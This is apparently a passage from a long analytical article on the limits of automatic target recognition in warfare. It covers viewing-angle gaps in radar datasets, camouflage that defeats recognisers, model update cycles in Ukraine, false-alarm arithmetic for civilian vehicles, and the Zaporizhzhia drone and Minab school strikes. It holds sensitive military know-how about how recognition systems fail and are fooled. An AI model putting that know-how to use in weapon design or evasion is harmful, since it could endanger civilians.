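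Accuracy depended mainly on how far the test angle was from the nearest training angle. It averaged 57 per cent at a gap of 15 degrees, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Networks trained on a single angle scored between 83 and 89 per cent when tested at that angle. MSTAR's standard test has a gap of two degrees, which helps to explain why it is so easy.

The averages combine very different results from different angles. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0 per cent at 45 degrees, but one trained at 45 degrees scored only 41.6 per cent at 60 degrees, although the gap was 15 degrees in both cases. Shaya thinks this is probably because shadows and the brightest reflecting points change fastest when the radar looks steeply down. A rule that allowed any gap of up to 15 degrees would therefore be far too lenient for steep views.

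Training at more angles did not help when the number of images stayed fixed. For a test at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0 per cent accuracy, and training at both 30 and 60 degrees gave 71.3 per cent. Adding images from 15 degrees instead lowered accuracy to 63.9 per cent, because they replaced more useful images from 30 degrees.

More training images might change this, though perhaps not when the gap between angles is large. Liu and colleagues trained another version of ConvNeXt on more than twice as many images from 15 degrees as Shaya used. It scored 63.2 per cent at 30 degrees, against 54.6 in Shaya's experiment, but 21.3 per cent at 60 degrees, against 22.4. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in other ways, but it suggests that extra images from one angle are a poor substitute for images from the angle at which the model is tested.

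### When some vehicles are missing at one angle

An army's image library is likely to be uneven, and may show a common truck from every angle but a rare missile launcher from only one. Shaya's third experiment imitated this by training networks on images from two angles and testing them on images from the second. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types had 115 training images at each angle. The other ten had all 230 of their images at the first angle and none at the second. Shaya ran the experiment four times so that each type was missing from the second angle once, and compared the results with those of networks trained without any images from the test angle.

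| Training angle of the missing vehicles → test angle | Accuracy when all 40 types lack images at the test angle | Accuracy on the missing ten when the other 30 have them | Accuracy on the other 30 | Images of missing vehicles given the name of one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

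Adding images at the test angle for most vehicles in the library made the network worse at recognising the rest. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the remaining vehicles fell from 22.4 to 9.0 per cent, and the network misidentified 89.5 per cent of their images as vehicles it had seen at the test angle. These mistakes made up about 98 per cent of its errors on the remaining vehicles, compared with about 77 per cent if it had chosen among the wrong names at random.

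Shaya calls this the partial-library effect. It probably occurs because every training image taken at 60 degrees showed one of the same 30 vehicles, so the network could reduce its errors by learning that anything seen from 60 degrees must be one of them. This is a learned version of the closed-world assumption, because the network treats a vehicle with no training images at 60 degrees as one that never appears at that angle.

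A developer could easily overlook the problem. At the 30-degree gap, the network scored 81.1 per cent on the vehicles that had images at the test angle, and a developer without images of the others could not test the network on them.

Shaya describes the errors as confident misidentifications, but the study reports the names the network gave, not the probabilities it assigned to them. The network also had no option to answer "unknown". Requiring a minimum score might have caught some of the errors, but the experiment does not show how many.

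Shaya proposes a remedy that doesn't require a better network. The radar's depression angle is known when it takes an image, so the software could compare that angle with the angle of the nearest library entry for each candidate vehicle. When the gap is large, it could abstain and defer to an analyst.

It is hard to decide which vehicles should count as candidates. Suppose the library has images of a missile launcher only at 15 degrees and of a truck at every angle, and the network labels the launcher "truck" in an image taken at 60 degrees. If the software checks only the truck, it finds no gap in the library and accepts the label. If it checks every vehicle, it finds that the launcher is missing at 60 degrees, but it will then send every image taken at that angle to the analyst. Checking only the vehicles with the highest scores would be a compromise, but the partial-library effect tends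 to push the launcher out of that group. Shaya did not test any version of the rule.

The rule also covers only the depression angle. Liu and colleagues' 60-degree sector test showed that the direction a vehicle is facing matters too, and the software has to estimate that direction from the image. The rule would not flag unfamiliar ground seen from a familiar angle. An autonomous weapon with no analyst to consult would have to hold fire whenever the rule required it to defer.

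The study has other limits. It tested angles in steps of 15 degrees, so it cannot show how quickly accuracy falls within the first few degrees. It used only the brightness of the radar echoes, not their phase, which some recognisers also use. The partial-library experiment covered only three pairs of angles and one way of dividing the vehicles. The percentages would probably change with another network or another set of vehicles, but the effect appeared in every training run and was large at gaps of 30 and 45 degrees.

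### Accuracy drops in US military use

Reports from the US military are older and much less detailed, but they describe similar failures. In late 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. It had been trained on data from a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The Air Force then tested it on data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson said that the recogniser was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90 per cent confident in its answers.

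The 90 per cent was therefore the program's own confidence, not its score in an earlier test. Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test does not isolate the effect of the angle. But it is an example of high confidence in wrong answers, which Shaya's study did not measure.

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone footage. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. Air Force Times attributes the figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and says Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. It gives no figure for human analysts in the same conditions, whose accuracy presumably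 also drops.

The most recent figures come from a book on Maven by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The software also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten wrong detections per square kilometre. None of these figures comes with a test design comparable to Shaya's, so they are better evidence that accuracy dropped than of how far.

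Maven improved when its developers obtained images from the new surroundings. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss how the early algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, and began to find the Russian columns heading for Kyiv. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that by May 2022 an American army corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help, and that on one day it passed 267. That count does not measure accuracy. Maven also performed poorly until the new images were available, and a weapon that was already attacking targets on its own would have made its mistakes during that period.

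Some observers think the technology is now good enough and that armed forces have been slow to adopt it. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, argues that computer vision is technically mature for analysing imagery, and cites change detection and the monitoring of objects over time as proven uses. This is compatible with Shaya's results, because change detection compares new images of a place with earlier ones, while a recogniser sent to a new front may have no earlier images of its surroundings.

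## New vehicles, improvised armour and the updating of libraries

Even a recogniser trained on images from the front where it is used goes out of date, because armies keep changing their vehicles. The war in Ukraine has produced many examples, though there is little public evidence of how these changes affect recognition software.

### Sheds, tyres and stripes

In 2024 Russian crews began covering tanks with steel sheds to protect them from drones. TWZ's *Bizarre Turtle Tank Appears In Ukraine With Shell Covering It Nearly Completely* describes an early example, whose shell severely limited the crew's view and the tank's movement. The tank inside may be a T-72, which is in every library, so the shed breaks the assumption that a listed vehicle looks as it did in training. But so little of the T-72 remains visible that a developer could just as reasonably treat the "turtle tank" as a new class.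 A person who sees one pushing a mine plough across a field can guess that there is a tank inside. There seems to be no public test of how a recogniser would classify it.

Cages and nets change a vehicle less. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, reports that Ukrainian developers test their models on tanks under anti-drone nets, but it gives no scores.

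The best evidence concerns aircraft. In 2023 Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of its bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that’s a plane", according to TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. Moore gave no error rates, but anyone looking at the satellite photographs can still see a bomber with tyres on it.

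In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian trucks with white stripes or swirls painted over dark green. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, points out that the paint makes the trucks easier for people to see, so it makes sense only as a defence against software. It may do little against infrared cameras. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says in the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the training images. The robotics expert De Cubber told the broadcaster RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's database would certainly affect its detector. Humphreys and De Cubber are both predicting from how such software works, and Newdick considers the effect unproven.

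### Familiar cars, decoys and robots

Russian troops have also attacked on motorcycles and in civilian cars. A recogniser may correctly classify these vehicles as motorcycles and cars, but their use in attacks breaks the assumption that a vehicle's appearance shows whether it is military. ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting kit described by CSIS, can detect civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery, and locks on from a kilometre away. CSIS found that Ukrainian forces left the decision to attack to a human operator.

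Decoys such as inflatable tanks are deliberate confusers, unlisted objects built to match a listed one. CSIS reports that they confound both algorithms and human operators, but also that AI software can pick out decoys that deceive the human eye. It gives no figures for either claim. Whether software can detect a decoy probably depends on the sensor, since a thermal camera can show whether a vehicle's engine has run recently.

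Ground robots break the assumption that the list of classes is complete. Ukraine approved 33 ground robotic systems in the first nine months of 2024, about one every eight days, and in December 2024 it attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with dozens of ground robots and no infantry. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that drones and ground robots were replacing infantry in many places by early 2026. Both sides need to add classes for these robots to their recognisers, Russia to find them and Ukraine to avoid attacking its own. CSIS reports no recognition results for them.

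Some drones can attack a new vehicle that is not in a target library. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, describes machine vision that stores an image of a target and follows it as it moves. If an operator chooses the target, the drone only has to track it, and a turtle tank need not be harder to track than any other tank. But *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a second common use, in which an unmanned system enters an assigned area, detects a target autonomously and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". This use depends on what the model has learned to recognise.

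### From footage to an updated weapon

The best-documented update cycle is that of Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry. The team builds recognition models for Delta, the system Ukrainian forces use to share a live map of the battlefield.

The cycle starts with collecting footage. CSIS reports that in 2022 the team used fixed roadside cameras, which worked well while Russian columns were driving through northern Ukraine. When the Russians withdrew, the cameras and the models trained on the camera footage became much less useful. The team switched to drone video, which shows vehicles from other angles and at very different sizes. The ministry's detection system now processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month.

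People then mark and name the vehicles in selected frames. The ministry had too few staff for this, so volunteers and private companies helped, and the team wrote common rules on matters such as image resolution and season. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026), a developer who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard says the difficulty is getting enough properly labelled and cleaned data, rather than enough raw footage. Labelling, cleaning and training are the most expensive and time-consuming parts of the work.

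The next step is to train a model on part of the collection. Ukrainian developers favour small models for narrow jobs, such as analysing footage from one kind of drone. CSIS found that these models run on cheap chips, are quick to retrain and are more accurate at their job than a single large model.

The team tests the result on a separate set of images, which show a given tank in other colours or with camouflage, bushes or nets. This test is much more demanding than MSTAR's standard one, but it can include only disguises that somebody has already seen or thought of.

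Finally, the developer installs the new model in the weapon or sensor. This is easy for a sensor with a permanent connection, but presumably slower for drones already issued to soldiers, which keep the old model until somebody updates them.

Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, offers the closest thing to a published time for the whole update cycle. When a new type of weapon appears, Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings of it, and then they upgrade every station remotely. CSIS does not say how long the training, testing and upgrade take. There seems to be no equivalent figure for cameras, which may well need longer because a vehicle looks different from every side. The overnight retraining of Maven's models in 2022 covered only one step of the cycle.

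### The supply of footage in 2026

Much more combat footage became available to developers in June 2026, when the American company Enabled Intelligence began offering more than 500,000 hours of drone video from Ukraine, labelled for training. According to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026), approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can obtain it. The company did not disclose where the footage came from or which defence customers it has.

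Its chief executive, Peter Kant, said that the footage contains "every unpredictable scenario that a simulation can’t replicate". But footage can show only what has already happened. The striped trucks appeared about two weeks before the announcement, so the collection probably included few or none.

Ukraine announced in March that allies could train models on its data, and by August the Avengers collection held 5 million labelled frames. The frames come from tens of thousands of flights and are far more varied than the same number filmed continuously, which would take less than two days at 30 frames a second. In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the collection.

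Livingstone's (2026) *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* reports that Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to foreign developers to protect soldiers who are still fighting, but does not give the length of the delay. British companies cannot download the footage. Officials explain in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers send their training code to a secure platform instead.

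Russia has a similar service. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reported in October 2026 that more than 40 organisations were connected to a defence ministry database of drone footage. The ministry has also written a standard "classifier", apparently a common scheme of labels. The service checks developers' uploads for completeness and format, which would not catch a wrong label in the right format.

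Some of this data will also be of limited use in other wars. The Lowy Institute's *The truth about Russia's turtle tanks* describes the turtle tank as specific to this war and unlikely to appear in another. Vehicles in other wars may have disguises that no Ukrainian drone has filmed.

### Turning rejected inputs into a new class

Incremental learning adds classes to a trained network without retraining it from scratch. In one version, the software collects the inputs that the recogniser rejects as unknown, groups similar ones and makes each group a new class. In *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026) tried this on radio signals from 24 types of drone. They trained a network on 18 types and kept the other six as unknowns.

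The network turns each signal into a list of features. The software then compares these features with the average features of each known type, using nearly the same distance measure that Lincoln Laboratory used in 1995 to discard clutter. It picks the nearest type, but rejects the signal if its distance exceeds that type's limit, which is the average distance of the type's own training signals plus three standard deviations. If those signals had an average distance of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit would be 5.5, and the software would reject a signal at a distance of 7.

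Once enough rejected signals have accumulated, a clustering algorithm sorts them into groups with similar features. It tries different numbers of groups and chooses one that makes the groups compact and well separated. In the experiment, 92.1 per cent of the signals belonged to the most common drone type in their group, a measure known as purity. The algorithm split two of the six unknown types into two groups each, in one case probably because the drone transmits differently when hovering, recording and navigating. A tank with and without a net might become two classes in the same way.

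The researchers then trained the network on 60 signals from each new type, together with a few stored signals from each old type.

| Stored signals per old type | Accuracy on the 18 old types | Accuracy on the 6 new types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 98.7% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.5% |

Without stored signals, the network could no longer recognise any of the old types. The correct class in training was always one of the six new ones, so lowering the scores of all 18 old types always helped. This is an extreme form of the partial-library effect that Shaya found with viewing angles. Storing 90 signals, five for each old type, was enough to prevent it.

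The result is impressive for such a small store, but the test was fairly easy. Liu, Meer and colleagues used only one division into known and unknown types and added the new types after initial training, whereas in a war new types would arrive one after another. Their method also discards groups of low purity, and calculating purity normally requires the true labels, which operators in the field would not yet have.

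The pool of rejected signals would also be messier in the field. The researchers describe their limit as a 99.7 per cent boundary, so about 30 of every 10,000 signals from known drones would fall outside it. If only ten signals from a new drone arrived in the same period, three-quarters of the pool would come from known drones. Signals from a new drone that the recogniser misclassifies as a known one never enter the pool, and how often that happens depends on the rejection method.

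Even perfect grouping shows only that several objects resemble one another. If the software groups twenty images of an unfamiliar vehicle covered in welded plates, someone still has to find out what the vehicle is and who uses it.

### How an update can make a recogniser worse

Forgetting is easy to prevent, but developers can easily overlook it. In the drone experiment, the network that had forgotten all 18 old types was the most accurate on the new ones, so a developer who tested only the new types would have chosen it. Every update therefore needs a test on the old classes too, although developers will be more tempted to skip this test as updates become more frequent.

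Wrong labels are harder to deal with. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes a test that the US Air Force released in 2003 for recognisers that learn in the field. The recogniser classifies each image and then receives the correct answer, as if from a human analyst, so that it can adapt. In the first version this feedback was always correct, although the authors expected real feedback to contain errors.

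The Avengers team developed models to help people label footage, which saves time but could pass one model's errors on to the next. If a model suggests "truck" for a turtle tank and a volunteer accepts it, the next model will learn to label turtle tanks as trucks. The team's separate test images would reveal the error only if they included correctly labelled turtle tanks.

Correctly labelled training examples can also lead a model to misidentify objects. Newdick suggests that a drone could learn to hunt for the striped pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. Such a drone would then mistake a striped decoy or a civilian van with bold stripes for a target. De Cubber similarly argues for narrow target lists, so that a model trained on military buses does not extend the label to school buses. A model that has learned to find tanks under sheds, nets and scrap metal accepts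 a wider range of shapes as tanks, which may include some farm machinery.

### Encounters before the update

The argument that fast updates make the closed-world assumption harmless is fairly good when the main danger is overlooking a military truck. A missing vehicle soon enters the library, which is why Humphreys expects any particular dazzle pattern to have a "brief shelf life". The system misses a few striped trucks, but analysts who see the footage recognise them anyway, and the next model detects them.

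The number of errors before an update is roughly r × p × T, where r is the number of encounters with the new object per week, p is the share that the recogniser gets wrong and T is the length of the update cycle in weeks. With 100 encounters a week and half of them wrong, a one-week cycle allows 50 errors and a one-day cycle about seven. The numbers could be large in practice. *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives a figure for an earlier stage of the war. If 1 per cent of those 12 000 detections involved something new, there would be 120 such detections in a one-week cycle.

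T also cannot reach zero, because the footage for the update comes from the first encounters. Humphreys estimates that a classifier would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles. One video can supply many frames, and simulated images can help, but somebody has to see the new pattern before simulating it. Rare vehicles take the longest to add because there is the least footage of them.

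The adversary can also make changes faster than developers can respond. Speaking about the bombers, Moore told the news site DefenseScoop that the urgency comes from how little time it takes to throw tyres on a plane compared with training a model. Painting on a new pattern takes similarly little effort. CUAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three-year drone technology pact* mentions reports that drone designs in Ukraine evolve every six weeks. If every new design sounded different and each update took exactly a week, an acoustic library would lack the current design about a sixth of the time.

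Ukraine's published results are consistent with a race of this kind, though they don't prove it. According to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, the defence ministry said in 2025 that Avengers identified about 70 per cent of enemy equipment in video. The ministry gave the same figure in August 2026, after another year of new data. Targets may have become harder to identify as the models improved, or the ministry may have repeated an old number. It did not say how many of the missed targets were new types, or how often the software labelled other things as targets.

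Fast updating is a much weaker defence against false acceptance. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies an unfamiliar civilian vehicle as a military one in its library and attacks it, an update can only prevent similar attacks later.

The developers may never learn of the weapon's mistake. Ukrainian companies are making drones more autonomous largely because jamming cuts the link to the operator. A drone that has lost its link and destroys itself in the attack sends back no video of what it hit. Unless another drone films the strike, the next training set will not include the error.

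## Civilian objects that resemble military targets

An unfamiliar civilian vehicle that software labels as military is usually a look-alike, meaning that it resembles a target in the sensor's data but could be distinguished from one with more data or a better sensor. Other errors involve shared-use objects, such as a model of pickup truck or a kind of warehouse that both soldiers and civilians use. No image of such an object can show whether it is military. Errors also occur with changed-use objects, which were military when the data on them was gathered but have since become civilian, such as a barracks that now houses families. A better recogniser can reduce errors about look-alikes but helps much less with shared or changed use.

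### Look-alikes

Whether a car looks like a military vehicle depends partly on the sensor. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about eight cells of a radar image with 1-metre resolution, 90 cells at 0.3 metres and 360 at 0.15 metres. Liu and colleagues note that the large satellite SAR collections are mostly coarser than 1 metre, which makes small objects such as vehicles hard to classify in complex scenes. Airborne radars reach 0.1 to 0.3 metres. The same car may therefore resemble a military vehicle in a satellite image but not in a drone image. Similarly, Lincoln Laboratory's recogniser rejected most HMMWVs only in its sharpest images.

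A developer can also train the recogniser on civilian look-alikes, so that "tractor" becomes one of its possible answers. This needs images of tractors and tanks taken under the same conditions, but public radar datasets tend to cover mainly one kind of vehicle or the other. MSTAR consists mostly of military vehicles and ATRNet-STAR entirely of civilian ones. The smaller collections that Liu and colleagues list tend to have the same gap. NUAAminiSAR shows eight military vehicles and an aircraft, while CV Domes and Gotcha show civilian vehicles. A network trained on both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR could separate military from civilian vehicles almost perfectly by learning which radar took each image. It might then misclassify a tractor imaged by the MSTAR radar.

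### Twenty targets among 2,000 civilian vehicles

Civilian vehicles, like the confusers in Richards's test, can make up most of what a good recogniser labels as targets if there are enough of them. Suppose a district contains 20 targets and 2,000 civilian vehicles. The recogniser detects 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly labels 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles as targets (its false-alarm rate). It therefore labels 0.95 × 20 = 19 targets correctly and 0.02 × 2,000 = 40 civilian vehicles wrongly. Only 19 of the 59 vehicles it labels as targets, about a third, are targets.

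In general, with T targets, C civilian vehicles, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of named vehicles that are targets is

dT / (dT + fC).

Better detection barely helps here. If the recogniser found all 20 targets, the share would rise only from 32 to 33 per cent. A lower false-alarm rate helps much more:

| False-alarm rate | Targets named | Civilian vehicles named as targets | Share of named vehicles that are targets |
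|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 40 | 32% |
| 1% | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 0.5% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 2 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 19 | 0.2 | 99% |

Detection stays at 95 per cent throughout the table, but requiring a closer match to lower the false-alarm rate usually makes the recogniser miss more targets. This can still be worthwhile. If a stricter threshold cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent and detection to 60 per cent, the recogniser would correctly identify 12 targets and mistake two civilian vehicles for targets. The force would miss seven more targets but misidentify 38 fewer civilian vehicles.

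Detection may be poor even with a lenient threshold. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted in Air Force Times, said that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. At 50 per cent detection and 2 per cent false alarms, only a fifth of the vehicles the system identified as targets would be targets.

Requiring two sensors to agree is another way to lower the false-alarm rate. If a radar and an infrared camera each produced false alarms on 2 per cent of civilian vehicles, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about only 0.04 per cent. Detection of military targets would fall from 95 to about 90 per cent. But the errors are probably related, since a tractor that has just been ploughing has both a large metal body, which shows up on radar, and a hot engine, which shows up in infrared.

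A single false-alarm rate also hides large differences between types of vehicle. The 40 false alarms might all come from 100 tractors among the 2,000 vehicles, if the recogniser mistakes 40 per cent of tractors for targets. In a farming district where 500 of the 2,000 vehicles are tractors, the same recogniser would produce 200 false alarms, and only 9 per cent of the vehicles it identified as targets would be targets. A rate measured in a city may therefore be badly wrong for the countryside.

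The false-alarm rate per vehicle also depends on how many times the software checks each one. If a circling drone checks each vehicle ten times and a single match is enough to name a target, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent per check becomes 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent per vehicle. That would be 366 civilian vehicles instead of 40. This calculation overstates the increase because it assumes that errors on different checks are unrelated. Still, a published rate means little without a definition of what counts as one trial.

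Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to demonstrate. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester needs about 3,000 civilian vehicles in a row without a false alarm. ATRNet-STAR has 194,324 images, but they show only 40 types of vehicle, and repeated images of one bus are weak evidence about other buses.

### Vehicles and buildings in shared use

A correct label is not enough to determine whether a vehicle that both soldiers and civilians use is a military objective, as in the ICRC's example of the bus that carried soldiers for a time. The MSTAR library contains two such vehicles. Armies use the D7 bulldozer to dig positions and builders use it to make roads, while the ZIL131 truck has both military and civilian owners.

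Suppose the 20 targets in the district are unarmed pickups that carry ammunition, and 200 of the 2,000 civilian vehicles are pickups of the same model. A recogniser that always identified the model correctly would flag all 220. Only 9 per cent of them would be targets, compared with 32 per cent in the original example, which had an imperfect recogniser. Improving the camera or the network cannot raise this figure as long as the pickups look the same.

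If fighters have mounted a machine gun on the back of a pickup, software can learn to distinguish it from similar civilian pickups by detecting the gun. But a pickup carrying ammunition under a tarpaulin looks the same as one carrying covered sacks of flour.

Evidence from outside the image can help distinguish civilian objects from military targets. A drone might follow a truck from an ammunition depot to a gun position, or an analyst might connect the truck with intercepted radio messages. Ship recognition already depends on outside information. Liu and colleagues write that researchers can label radar images of ships with data from global ship-tracking systems, although wrong labels remain a significant problem. Ships broadcast their own identity to these systems, and an adversary has good reason to falsify it.

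The ICRC has proposed limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, so their target libraries would exclude vehicle models that both soldiers and civilians use. A weapon could then attack a pickup only by mistaking it for a target in its library. The limit would make these weapons much less useful against a force that moves mainly in civilian cars, as some Russian assault troops have done, but would matter little against an armoured column.

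### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone that had apparently chosen its own target exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The evidence does not suggest that the drone's software confused a civilian object with a military one.

The fullest account is *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report based on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact point to hit. Officials said they had examined the code on the drone's unencrypted computer and found that developers had trained the software to recognise certain types of target,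 such as propane tanks. Kramer calls propane tanks the "most likely" choice at the petrol station but does not list every type. The report does not indicate that the software was looking for people.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach to the propane tanks, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore a navigation failure. If the drone had flown correctly and recognised a propane tank, it would still have hit what is ordinarily a civilian object, because the people who prepared it had made such tanks its target. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test flights in the city at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. A petrol station that supplies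 an army may be a military objective, but an image of its tanks does not show who buys the fuel.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why the investigators believe the drone was autonomous. It had no antenna for contacting an operator, and it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which can run recognition software, in drones of this kind. The missing antenna and radio silence would also fit an older drone that flies to fixed coordinates, so the claim that this one selected its own target depends mainly on the computer and its code.

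The investigators belong to one side in the war, so their findings call for some caution. Meduza notes that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from those pictures. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS considers these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system. Her judgement concerns the drone's autonomy and does not imply that its recogniser made an error.

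### Changed use and the school at Minab

A target list becomes less accurate over time if nobody updates it. If 1 per cent of the remaining military buildings on a list of 1,000 became civilian each year, about 96 would be civilian after ten years. A recogniser needs new images to correct the list. It can compare them with older ones and flag differences such as a new wall, but many changes of use are invisible from above. For example, families could move into an empty barracks without altering the roof.

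On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. United Nations and Iranian officials reported at least 168 deaths, including more than 100 children under 12, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A later United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

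The school had once been inside the perimeter of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the compound was built between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The change of use was therefore about ten years old and visible in public images.

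In March, people who knew the results of a preliminary military investigation said that US Central Command, which ran the operation, had relied on target coordinates based on outdated data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error had probably caused the mistake and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The newspaper reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with the Pentagon's Maven Smart System to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

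Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also reported that its sources blamed people. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. Semafor could not establish whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

Later reports described a larger role for software. In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence, and that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck that intelligence out of "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had used outdated data, satellite images and Maven, according to a summary on a Ukrainian news site (Калинин, *Провал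 разведки и технологий*, 2026).

凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of apparently the same Bloomberg report, states that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old images and excessive reliance on AI. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

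The July and September reports are hard to reconcile. If Maven displayed the warnings and staff ignored them, the software worked and more alerts might not have helped. If staff waited for a warning that Maven was never designed to give, they misunderstood the system. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program, or if different people made different mistakes.

AI may well have contributed to the strike, but there is no public evidence of a recognition error. The Maven Smart System handles intelligence and strike planning as well as recognition, so its involvement does not imply that a recogniser examined the school. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. Even if it did, it could have taken the site from an old database entry without analysing an image. None of the reports describes software classifying a current image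 of the school as a military building. The headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) goes too far, since the investigators reportedly named several causes.

The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry when EconoTimes reported on the case on 23 October, so the uncertainty remains. That day the retired general David Petraeus said that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

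The reported facts fit the older form of the closed-world assumption, from databases. The main database listed the site as military, and a note contradicting that entry was in another system.

### Better sensors and no-strike lists

Defenders of automated targeting can reply that better sensors reduce all these errors, as do no-strike lists, which record places that a force must not attack, such as hospitals and schools. The two measures help in different cases.

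Better sensors are a good way to distinguish look-alikes and can lower the false-alarm rate. In the example of 20 targets, a drop from 2 to 0.1 per cent spares 38 civilian vehicles. But sensors can't show who is using a pickup that looks the same in military and civilian use. When an object's use has changed, a better sensor helps only if the change is visible and a person or software examines a new image before the attack. At Minab, the existing satellite images were apparently good enough to show the football pitch.

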